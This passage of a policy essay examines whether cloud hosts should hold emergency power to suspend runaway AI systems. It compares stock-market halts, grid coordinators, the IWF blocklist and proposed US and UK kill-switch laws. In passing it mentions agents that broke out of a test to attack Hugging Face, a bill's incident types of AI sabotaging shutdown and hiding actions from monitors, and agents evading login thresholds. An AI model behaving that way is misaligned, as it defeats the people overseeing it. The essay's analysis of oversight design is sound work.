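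OpenAI extended Cursor's access instead of cutting it off on 12 November, and gave no new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reported. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement that would keep OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had renamed Grok Build, and add the Astra models that OpenAI had planned to withhold. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the deal included stronger protections on how people could use the models and their outputs, and that neither company had disclosed the financial terms.

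Clubic pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why it changed its mind. It repeated guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent it computing power. Nobody has confirmed either. The new protections may have solved the problem, but OpenAI could have made the same threat, granted the same extension and signed the same confidential agreement if it had only been using safety to get a better deal.

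Microsoft's 2025 decision about the Israeli military was politically far more contentious, but outsiders had more information with which to judge it. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said that Microsoft did not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. The company's review used its own business records, not the customer's data, and found evidence that supported parts of the reporting.

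Microsoft had a rule and described its evidence, and it acted after journalists had made the main allegation. But employees had been protesting for months against its work for the Israeli military, and in May the company had said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It may have acted on principle, to protect its reputation or to calm its staff, and quite possibly for all three reasons.

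Outsiders can check whether the facts fit the rule, even though they can't work out how much each motive mattered. Checking the facts is also more useful, because a company with mixed motives may still be right. Favouritism is harder to check for, because Microsoft may have other government customers who break the same rule and whom no journalist has investigated.

The second premise therefore holds for many decisions that infrastructure companies make now. It holds less well for an emergency with a measurable trigger, such as a count of attempted logins, because a host acting on that count has less room to present a business decision as a safety decision than OpenAI had with Cursor. The premise is strongest for emergencies that the written rules don't cover.

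### Hosting a competitor

Cloud companies often have a financial interest in the AI developers they might have to shut down. Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. All three also sell computing power to those developers' competitors. Google develops its own Gemini models while renting processors to Anthropic.

SpaceX has an even more direct conflict of interest. It owns xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, and Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month to use its data centres, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by Clubic. If one of Anthropic's models went wrong in those data centres, SpaceX would have to decide whether to suspend a competitor.

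SpaceX might instead delay a shutdown if it expected to lose Anthropic's payments, which come to about $1.7 million an hour at that price. This makes the conflict worse in one way, because an outsider who knew about both interests still could not predict whether SpaceX would act too quickly or too slowly, and so could not correct for the bias.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will be in a similar position. The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026) reported the purchase that September. Hugging Face hosts models from many developers, including Google, which designs its own AI chips and sells them to other data centres. If a developer published a model that ran especially well on Google's chips, and somebody warned that the model was dangerous, a company owned by Nvidia would decide whether to remove it. Nvidia's promise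 to keep the site open is reassuring about ordinary access, but it doesn't settle who should judge that warning.

Companies don't always follow their financial interests, though. Amazon's warning in June led to the suspension of models made by Anthropic, a company it had invested in. Amazon also develops its own models, so the example is imperfect, but it is a reason not to assume that a financial stake will determine a company's decision.

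Other professions manage conflicts of interest by disclosing them or by handing the case to somebody else. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties can step aside for another judge. A host can't step aside so easily, because it may be the only company able to switch off the machines in time. It can carry out somebody else's decision, but it would then give up much of the emergency role that worries its critics.

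### From responsibility to power

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh argues that expecting companies to police their customers gives the companies power over them. He calls this the "reverse Spider-Man principle", because it reverses Spider-Man's motto that with great power comes great responsibility. If we blame a company for what its customers do, it will need to watch them, investigate them and sometimes refuse to serve them.

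He gives the example of *Castaneda v. Olsher* (2007), in which a mobile home park resident who was injured in a shootout involving gang members sued his landlord for renting to one of them. The California Supreme Court declined to make landlords responsible for keeping gang members out, because it expected that landlords would then turn away anybody who might belong to a gang, including families whose teenage children dressed like gang members.

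A compute provider that expected blame for every runaway agent would have a similar incentive. It could reject customers who test AI systems for security flaws, since their work looks dangerous, or small start-ups with unusual workloads and no staff on call at night. Most of these customers would have done nothing wrong. The provider would never have to suspend them or hear their appeals, because it would not have accepted them.

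Volokh also describes how a legal duty can grow without anyone rewriting it. American employers have long had to take reasonable care not to hire people who will harm others. Until at least the late 1960s, this didn't require checking every applicant's criminal record nationwide, because such checks cost too much. As they became cheaper, employers who skipped them found it harder to argue that they had taken reasonable care, and people with criminal records found it harder to get jobs.

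The same could happen with AI monitoring. A host might begin by counting attempted logins to outside machines. Once AI tools can cheaply examine what every customer's software is doing, a host that chooses not to use them may look negligent after the next attack. Hosts that adopt the tools for this legitimate reason would also gain a detailed view of their customers' work, including that of competitors.

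An emergency role could give Cloudflare a public-safety reason to collect information it already wanted. Help Net Security reported that the company had proposed a way to identify the original operator of an AI agent that visits a website through somebody else's platform. Cloudflare designed the tool for everyday access decisions, and it would help a website charge the operator or turn away a competitor's agent. The same information would be very useful to investigators if the agent were attacking people. Cloudflare accepted that the idea might not suit situations in which privacy or anonymity is important.

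A reasonable reply is that compute providers already have a lot of this information. They can often tell from billing records alone that a competitor is training a large model. The identity checks and records that Heim and colleagues proposed would add relatively little to what a provider knows about its largest customers.

More intrusive measures, such as checking what a model is doing, keeping the records for years or sharing them with other hosts, would give companies information they don't need for billing. A contract or law could limit the use of this information to emergencies, but a breach would be hard to detect. An executive who looked at a monitoring dashboard before setting the prices a competitor pays would leave much less evidence than one who shut the competitor down.

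Volokh treats this growth of power as a drawback to weigh, not as proof that companies should never be responsible for their customers. His principle is also a stronger objection to requiring companies to stop emergencies than to permitting them to do so. Policing customers is expensive and annoys even those who behave well, so a provider usually has good reasons to leave them alone if it is free to. A legal duty removes that restraint, along with a source of competition, because no provider can attract customers by promising not to watch them. Permission, however, leaves the provider with more discretion over whom to suspend. To avoid both problems, a legislature would have to make the duty very narrow.

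### Taking the role back

Suppose a cloud company acts as an emergency regulator for five years. It hires an emergency team, buys monitoring software and gets to know officials who call it when they are worried. The team members' careers depend on there being emergencies. Volokh warns that people in this position may look for further reasons to use their power, and that companies can excuse their mistakes by saying that society asked them to do the policing.

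Courts have sometimes prevented such a role from developing. In the early 1900s, American prosecutors wanted telephone and telegraph companies to cut off suspected illegal betting operations. Some courts refused, and one said that common carriers, which must serve everybody alike, "are not the censors of public or private morals". Other courts sided with the prosecutors. But it is easier for a court to stop a company from taking on this role than to end it once the company has a department doing the work.

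Social media provides less clear evidence for the fifth premise. The largest American platforms greatly expanded their moderation from the mid-2010s under pressure from the public and Congress, which fits the fear that a modest role will grow. But in January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, so companies can also give up responsibilities when the political mood changes.

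However, Meta kept its ability to remove posts and chose to use it differently, without any public body taking power away from it. OpenAI similarly dropped its Cursor plan when it decided that a new agreement was better. The fifth premise is more convincing in this narrower form. Companies may be able to leave an emergency role whenever it stops suiting them, while a government that depends on them may struggle to remove them. That would be bad for the public, which could lose the service at short notice and still be unable to end it.

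A fixed end date would help only if someone else were ready to take over by then. Otherwise legislators would have to choose between extending the companies' role and having no emergency response, and they would probably extend it.

### The price of a night shift

Complying with emergency rules would cost a small host proportionally far more than a large one. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which requires at least five people working 40-hour weeks, allowing for holidays and illness. If each costs a hypothetical $200,000 a year, the host has to spend $1 million a year before it buys software or pays for an outside reviewer.

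AWS had an annual sales rate of $184 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Haranas, so it takes in $1 million about every three minutes. A host with sales of $10 million a year would have to spend that same $1 million, a tenth of its revenue, on the night shift. It would need to raise its prices or find a bigger company to buy it.

Exempting small hosts, as the DSA exempts them from some of its duties, would protect small businesses but weaken the emergency system. An agent can attack other computers from a single rented server, and anyone deliberately running such an agent would choose an exempt host.

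Small hosts could instead share a duty desk, much as small towns sometimes share a fire service. The desk would need permission to act on each host's machines, and the hosts would have to trust it with information about their customers. Sharing a desk seems better than buying the service from a large cloud company, which could then watch its smaller competitors' customers. A single supplier would also recreate the problem behind Cloudflare's outage, since one bad update could disrupt every host that used it.

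A small host might also be quicker to suspend customers. AWS can keep a suspicious customer online while its engineers investigate, and it can pay lawyers if the customer later sues. A company with two engineers may suspend anyone who sets off an alarm. Customers with unusual workloads would then have another reason to move to the largest providers.

No infrastructure company has this role yet, so nobody has measured the effect. It would also be hard to isolate later, because John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, already expects many of the new cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge. The costs of the role would not necessarily protect AWS from its most serious new competitors, such as SpaceX, which can afford a night shift. Small hosts are the most likely to suffer, and they matter to customers that large hosts have turned away, such as Parler.

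A public institute with its own night staff could prevent some of this entrenchment, because a small host might then need only someone to answer the phone and carry out an order. This would be much cheaper than expecting every host to detect and assess emergencies itself.

### The power already exists

The most obvious objection to the entrenchment argument is that infrastructure companies can already cut off customers without a new role. AWS dropped Parler under its ordinary terms, and Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli military unit without being appointed as a regulator. Refusing to define an emergency role would leave these powers intact. A defined role might at least limit them, by requiring companies to publish the conditions for using them or to submit to outside review.

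A written emergency role reduces a company's power only if the new rules replace some of its existing discretion, such as the right to suspend a customer for "safety" outside the procedure. If the rules only add to that discretion, the company can use the emergency procedure when the public wants it to look responsible and its acceptable use policy when it wants fewer constraints.

An official role can also extend the effect of the same decision to servers the company doesn't own, without giving it any new technical control. When AWS drops a customer under its own terms, other hosts are free to take that customer on. If AWS declares an emergency in a role that governments recognise, another host will hesitate to accept the customer, and a judge may be more inclined to defer to AWS.

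Defenders of the companies can reply that customers will leave a host that abuses its position, and in many cases customers can. Tom's Guide reported that if OpenAI cut Cursor off, Cursor's users could connect their own OpenAI account, which would not work with every feature, install OpenAI's coding extension, or use a different model. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's business, and a co-founder of Anthropic promptly said that his company would provide more computing power for its own models in Cursor. The Guardian reported that the Israeli unit had also begun moving its recordings elsewhere within days of the August story.

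Competition between hosts protects customers much less in an emergency. Suspending a dangerous system achieves very little if the operator can restart it at another host ten minutes later, so emergency suspensions work better when other hosts also refuse the system. But the more hosts refuse it, the fewer alternatives the customer has if the first host made a mistake, and if they all refuse, the customer has nowhere to go.

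States also abuse shutdown powers, which is a problem for critics of corporate power who may prefer to give the switch to the state. In January 2011, Egypt's government ordered internet providers to cut off most of the country during mass protests. A government could misuse a switch for AI systems in the same way, and unlike a cloud company, it could also arrest the people who ran them. The June suspension of Anthropic's models showed that an elected government can also act on vague grounds. Voters can eventually remove a government and courts can overrule it, but neither is much help to a group that needs its service restored immediately.

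Private ownership provides some protection against government pressure, because a company can refuse an official's request or ask a judge to examine it, as OVH did with WikiLeaks. The protection is weaker when the market is concentrated. An official who wanted a system shut down could close off about 61% of the cloud market to it by persuading only three companies, and large cloud companies have government contracts they may not want to risk. If they had also spent years working with the same officials on emergencies, their staff might see an informal request as part of the job.

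## Ways of limiting a private emergency power

A hosting company can more easily refuse an official's private request if a rule already specifies who may declare an emergency and how long it lasts. Other industries have had such rules for decades. Private companies can halt all trading in American shares or order a utility to cut off a city's electricity, and a British charity compiles the list of web pages that most of the country's internet providers block. All three arrangements have gone wrong at some point, and people writing rules for AI can learn from those failures.

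### Halts on the stock exchanges

The main US stock exchanges belong to profit-making companies, and they all stop trading if share prices fall far enough in one day. The exchanges wrote the rule, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, had to approve it. The rule sets fixed thresholds for falls in the S&P 500, an index of large companies, so nobody at the exchange has to judge whether investors are panicking. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither halt applies in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20% closes the market for the rest of the day.

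The exchanges chose these numbers partly because earlier ones had worked badly. After the crash of 1987, they set the triggers in points on the Dow Jones index rather than percentages. By October 1997 shares had risen so much that the first trigger, 350 points, was a fall of less than 5%. That trigger stopped trading for half an hour, and when the market reopened, prices fell quickly to the second trigger, which closed it early. Some investors had apparently hurried to sell before they lost the chance. Chinese regulators had a similar problem in January 2016 with triggers at 5% and 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days of the year, and the regulators dropped the system.

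The American halts worked more smoothly in March 2020, when the 7% trigger went off on four days. On one of them, 16 March, the index still finished about 12% down, so the halt gave investors a pause but didn't end the fall. The SEC can review the rule, but nobody appeals against a particular halt, because the halt would be over before anyone could hear the appeal.

### Orders on the electricity grid

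Reliability coordinators watch over large sections of the North American grid. Many are nonprofit companies, such as MISO in the Midwest and ERCOT in Texas. If a line is overloaded or demand exceeds supply, the coordinator can order a power plant to produce more or a utility to cut customers off. The utility must obey unless the order is physically impossible, unsafe or illegal. Another nonprofit, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, writes the standards, and a federal commission approves them and can punish violations.

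Coordinators have more discretion than exchanges. Engineers calculate in advance how much power the important lines can carry, and operators must correct the most dangerous overloads within 30 minutes, but the coordinator chooses how.

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. The regional grid coordinator, MISO, didn't see how much trouble Ohio's grid was in because its main tool for analysing the grid was out of action for much of the afternoon, partly because an engineer had forgotten to switch an automatic function back on. An American and Canadian task force concluded that cutting off customers around Cleveland and Akron in time could have prevented the wider blackout. Grid reliability standards were voluntary then, and Congress made them compulsory two years later. But a compulsory order would not have helped much in 2003, because MISO didn't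 know it needed to give one.

During a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, ERCOT ordered power cuts when the grid was minutes from collapse. Utilities then cut power to some of the gas facilities that supplied power plants, which made the shortage worse. The state attributed 246 deaths to the storm. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT shares the state's immunity from lawsuits, even though it is a private nonprofit. A legislature that gave compute providers an emergency role might also give them immunity, and a wrongly suspended customer would then be unable to sue.

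### A blocking list for internet providers

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a charity funded by internet companies. Its analysts examine reported web pages and list those that show child sexual abuse, and providers that use the list block them. The IWF applies Parliament's definition of the crime rather than its own standard of decency, but no court examines a page before the IWF lists it. The IWF keeps the list secret because publishing it would help people find the images.

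In December 2008 the IWF added to its blocklist a Wikipedia article about a 1976 Scorpions album whose cover showed a naked girl. To block the page, several large providers sent their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared machines. Wikipedia could no longer tell those customers apart, so its protections against vandalism stopped many of them from editing anything. On appeal, the IWF confirmed that the image was potentially illegal, but its board removed the page from the list after four days because the image was old and easy to find elsewhere.

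The IWF later asked Lord Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, to audit its work against human rights law. His 2014 report was broadly favourable but recommended stronger independent oversight, including of appeals. A cloud company could commission a similar audit without waiting for a law. The audit would be more convincing if someone outside the company chose the auditor, but it would be too slow to help a customer who had just been cut off.

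### The American bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system and would require large AI companies to be able to carry out the order. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas. Lieu argued that the suspension of Anthropic's models in June showed why the government needs a procedure in place before an emergency. Officials, he said, had to use a trade law with no risk thresholds or intermediate steps.

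In the text on the website of Lieu's office, dated 13 July, a company has to meet three conditions before the bill covers it:

- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates one.
- It makes the system available to others, for example as a hosted service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous year.

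A covered company would have to be able to stop the system running, suspend individual users and shut the system down completely. It would also have to report incidents within 15 days of learning about them. The bill recognises four kinds of incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
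- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, meaning adversarial testing in a controlled environment, or "other structured testing".

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Ted Lieu's office presented the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face attack and the June suspension, but it is unclear whether the emergency power would have applied to either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and the bill exempts structured testing. The government could argue that the exemption ended when the agents broke out of the controlled environment, but OpenAI could reply that they were still in structured testing, which the bill does not define.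 In June, officials were worried about what people might do with Fable. The bill allows an order only after an incident "has occurred", so a dangerous flaw that nobody has exploited would not be enough.

The fourth kind of incident is very broad. A customer service agent that hands out refunds to improve its ratings is arguably pursuing a goal its operator didn't intend, so the government could order its shutdown without showing that anybody suffered serious harm. The proportionality requirement would help, but defining the incident more carefully would be better.

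The secretary of homeland security would give the order through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would check that it had, and the secretary would send Congress a report, with no deadline. A company that ignored an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, and other violations could bring up to $2 million a day. A company at the $500 million threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day from its technology, so it could hardly afford to ignore an order.

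The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also take the case to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for the order, which would stay in force while the secretary reconsidered it.

Compute providers mostly fall outside the bill. A company that only rents chips to an AI developer doesn't appear to operate the developer's system or offer it to anyone, so the government could not use the bill to order that company to stop a runaway copy of the system. The bill could cover a cloud company's sale of access to a large model if the company earned enough from that service. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* noted that CISA would decide which companies and models the law covers.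 The bill requires the agency to update both definitions every year, so CISA might add compute providers later without another vote in Congress.

The 15-day deadline for reporting an incident is also too long for an emergency. OpenAI knew by 5 July that its agents had broken into its package system. If that had counted as an incident, OpenAI could have waited until 20 July to report it. OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out the connection on their own that same day.

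The U.S. Congress record lists the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

### Britain's last-resort clause

In June 2026 Alex Sobel, a British Labour MP, and 11 other MPs from several parties proposed a power that would apply directly to compute providers. Their new clause, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or AI systems running in them. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes the group's work with Sobel on the text.

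Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that MPs debated the amendment on 16 June, along with many others. It was not added to the bill, and in August Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, tabled a revised version in the House of Lords. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) gives the text. A minister could order a shutdown if they had reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational compromise of important computer networks, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines such a risk as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

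Within seven days the minister would have to give Parliament the reasons for the order and try to arrange a debate in both houses. Data centre operators and AI providers would have to install the necessary equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular exercises. Anyone who failed to meet these requirements could go to prison for up to two years. After a shutdown, operators and providers would have to report on the incident and put safeguards in place before restarting.

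The exercises are the most useful part of the clause, because a provider that has never practised a shutdown may discover during an emergency that it can't carry one out safely. The arrangements for review are much weaker. Companies can apply to the High Court, which could cancel a measure or award compensation, but this right covers the measures a minister takes to enforce the rules, such as closing premises. It doesn't expressly cover the original order to shut down. The Lords version also gets some of its own subsection numbers wrong, so the right to a hearing refers to the paragraph on prison sentences. Lawyers could easily fix these errors.

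The government rejected the proposal on 11 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not prevent people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Hale's *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (2026) reports a similar objection from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks one country's switch would give it little protection. Both objections are right about a system running abroad, but they are less convincing about one attacking British hospitals from a data centre in Britain, where the clause would have let ministers order a shutdown. Clement-Jones says that current law doesn't clearly give them that power. In November an executive at a software company wrote in TechRadar's *Why kill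 switches won’t contain AI incidents* that the proposal was gone.

The broader bill would still bring data centres under cyber security regulation. Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that it covers centres with at least one megawatt of computing equipment, or ten megawatts if a company uses the centre only for itself, and makes the communications regulator, Ofcom, responsible for them. Ofcom would then at least know which companies to contact in an emergency.

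The UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes a government clause that would let a minister order providers of essential services to stop using a supplier's product if it threatens national security. A minister could make a power company disconnect an AI system without turning it off for everyone else. This would be narrower than closing a data centre, and it would work on products from foreign companies. But the minister could withhold the reasons and forbid the power company to mention the order, so the public might never hear of it.

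In October the government added another amendment, which Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Discretion to inspect is easier to defend than discretion to shut down services, since a mistaken inspection doesn't take a service offline. But companies will reasonably want to know what could prompt an inspection.

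### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on what it calls superintelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to police themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

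An outside auditor could check that a company is able to shut down its own models, which would be an improvement. But the accord gives nobody the legal power to stop an AI system, and Amazon and Microsoft, which run the two largest clouds, weren't among the six. The accord is therefore not in the table below, which grades arrangements for stopping something in an emergency.

### Grades on the seven tests

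The grades for the two AI proposals assume that legislators passed them as written.

| Test | Exchange halts | Grid coordinators | IWF list | AI Kill Switch Act | UK last-resort clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of authority | Strong: SEC approved the rule | Strong: federal law | Partial: the law defines the images, but blocking is voluntary | Strong: federal law | Strong: act of Parliament |
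| Competence | Partial: the fall is obvious, the benefit of a halt less so | Strong, if the data is working | Strong: trained analysts | Partial: developers know their models, officials may not | Partial: ministers would depend on advisers |
| Fixed trigger | Strong: a public number | Partial: fixed limits, but a choice of responses | Partial: a legal definition with hard cases | Partial: deaths are countable, unintended goals are not | Weak: a minister's reasonable belief |
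| Proportionality | Strong: three graded steps | Partial: can cut off vital users | Partial: aims at pages, can disrupt sites | Strong: the order must be proportionate | Weak: no duty to try a lesser step |
| Openness | Strong: everyone sees the halt and the reason | Partial: public inquiries after big failures | Partial: published totals, secret list | Partial: report to Congress, but much stays confidential | Strong: reasons to Parliament in seven days |
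| Review | Partial: of the rule, not each halt | Partial: afterwards, by regulators | Partial: appeals, but no court beforehand | Partial: a court, with no deadline | Partial: a court, mainly for enforcement |
| Expiry | Strong: minutes, or the end of the day | Weak: when the coordinator cancels the order | Partial: entries go when the images do | Weak: none | Weak: none |

Other people would give some of the five, particularly the IWF, different grades, but it is hard to give any of them full marks for review. Limited review matters less for the exchanges because their halts are so short that an investor hardly needs an appeal. The two AI proposals combine limited review with no expiry date, so a company that the government shut down by mistake could stay offline for months while it waited for a court.

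### Why AI is harder than share prices

The exchanges can give up almost all discretion because the S&P 500 is a good measure of what worries them. A separate company calculates it from public prices, and everybody sees the same number at the same moment. AI has no equivalent measure. Somani and colleagues found no agreed warning signs for loss of control, and a compute provider's measurements show how heavily its machines are being used, but not whether a model is doing something dangerous. Attempted logins can be counted, but they measure only one kind of attack.

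A published limit on agents is also easier to evade than a trading halt tied to a stock index. If a host publishes a limit of 500 outside logins, a person running a hostile agent can tell it to stop at 499 or divide the work among ten accounts. A capable agent might do this without instructions. Investors adapt to halts too, as they did in New York in 1997, but they can't hide a fall in the index by spreading it over several exchanges.

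Trading halts also do less harm. Investors whose orders wait for 15 minutes still own their shares, while a hospital that loses its AI system may have to cancel operations. The electricity grid is a better comparison, because its coordinators also have to choose between people who all depend on the service. They can usually see where the electricity is going, but they don't always know what a customer uses it for, as happened with the gas facilities in Texas. A cloud host knows considerably less about how its customers use the service.

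The IWF's analysts examine pages that stay the same while they look at them, so its experience is more relevant to published model files than to an agent moving between machines. All three arrangements also depend on boundaries. Trading in American shares can be halted because the SEC's rules cover every American exchange, but an operator whose agent loses its host in Virginia can look for another in Singapore.

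### Setting the trigger in advance

A compute provider could use a fixed trigger for attacks it can count. The main weakness would probably be false alarms, even if the trigger seemed very accurate, because real attacks are rare. Suppose 20 of the million workloads a provider runs each year are attacks. A trigger that caught all 20 but also went off for one in every thousand harmless workloads would raise about 1,000 false alarms, which is about 98% of all its alarms.

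To limit the harm from false alarms, the provider could respond in graded steps, as the exchanges do. At the first alarm, it could block the workload's outside connections for 15 minutes while somebody phones the customer, and suspend the workload only if there was a second sign of an attack. In the example, 1,000 false alarms would then interrupt customers' connections for a total of 250 hours, compared with 24,000 hours if the provider suspended each workload for a day. Some attacks would do their damage before the second step, so the provider might need to suspend the workload at the first alarm if the target were, say, a hospital.

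Someone also has to keep the trigger up to date. The exchanges' 350-point trigger became too sensitive as prices rose, and a limit on logins could become too sensitive or too lax as ordinary agents do more. A yearly review by an outside body would be sensible, as would an immediate one after any serious mistake. The provider would still need a narrow power to act briefly in emergencies that no trigger covers, and would have to explain itself afterward.

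### Letting an outsider declare the emergency

The AI Kill Switch Act and the British clause both take the decision away from companies and give it to a politician. This answers the objection that a host shouldn't declare its own emergencies, but it relies on the politician being well informed and available. Under the American bill, one senior official would have to consult two others before giving an order. That seems right for shutting down a model with hundreds of millions of users, but it is too slow for stopping one rented server that is attacking a bank.

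The electricity grid uses a compromise in which government approves the rules, but a coordinator with engineers on duty all night gives the orders. ERCOT, which coordinates most of the Texas grid, doesn't own power plants or transmission lines, so it has little to gain from ordering one plant to run instead of another. An equivalent body for AI would own no data centres and develop no models. It could order any compute provider to suspend a workload, so SpaceX would not be the one deciding whether to shut down Anthropic.

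MISO's failure in 2003 shows that such a body would need live information from every provider. Collecting it would create a single record of what most AI companies are doing, and spies, thieves and curious officials would all want access to it. The coordinator could reduce the risk by receiving only alarms and the evidence behind them. But it would then depend on each provider to notice an attack, and the outside hosts apparently didn't notice the one in July.

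Someone also needs to oversee the body. If it had ERCOT's immunity from lawsuits, a customer could lose a business to a careless order and have no claim against anyone. A public compensation fund would be fairer, since the shutdown is for the public's benefit, but legislators may not want to pay for it.

### Suspensions that end by themselves

Automatic expiry is the easiest of these limits to adopt, because a host could add it to its contracts right away. A suspension might last 24 hours and then lapse unless a reviewer outside the company renewed it. The host would have to persuade the reviewer that the danger remained, rather than leaving the customer to prove that it had passed.

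A harmful system could restart at the deadline because a reviewer was ill or an email went astray. Gruetzemacher's warning about dormant copies makes this risk more serious, since a hostile system could wait out the deadline. The British clause avoids the risk by keeping the system off until its operator has found and corrected the fault. That is reasonable after a catastrophe, but an innocent company might have no fault to correct and therefore no way to restart.

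One answer is to let the host's authority expire before the restriction does. After 24 hours, the case would pass automatically to a public authority or independent reviewer, who could keep the system offline for a few more days while deciding. If nobody took up the case in that time, the system would come back online, perhaps with its outside connections still limited at first. This leaves some risk that a dangerous system would return without review, but the larger problem in that case would be the government's failure to find anyone to examine it for several days.

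Renewals can also become routine, as they often do with emergency laws. If each renewal had to be shorter than the last or supported by new evidence, it would be harder for a company to keep a customer offline through inertia.

### Several companies acting together

Besides running a shared duty desk for small hosts, a joint body could investigate an attack by a runaway AI system once, so that 20 hosts didn't each have to do it. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) plays a similar role for child sexual abuse imagery. If the system's operator then approached a second host, that host would already have the evidence, and all members would apply the same standard to everyone.

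The Wikipedia case shows the risk of acting together. One small charity made a debatable decision about one page, and within days customers of most of Britain's large providers were affected. A mistaken listing could do even more harm to a cloud customer, especially in Britain. In the debate on Sobel's clause, the chair of the Commons science committee cited an estimate that AWS and Microsoft hold 70% to 80% of the country's public cloud market, according to Hansard.

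Competition law is another obstacle. Rivals who agree not to serve a particular customer may be organising an illegal boycott, and an AI developer that competes with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have good reason to suspect one. A legislature could grant an exemption for emergencies, but that would allow the largest companies to do together what the law normally forbids.

The members could avoid much of this by sharing evidence instead of a blacklist. The joint body would send out the attacking addresses, the stolen passwords and a description of the software, and each host would decide whether the same activity was happening on its own machines. A customer who had fixed the problem could then move to another host without waiting to be removed from an industry-wide list. Separate decisions would take longer, so for an attack already spreading between hosts, the members might agree to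 suspend the workload everywhere for an hour while they reviewed the evidence.
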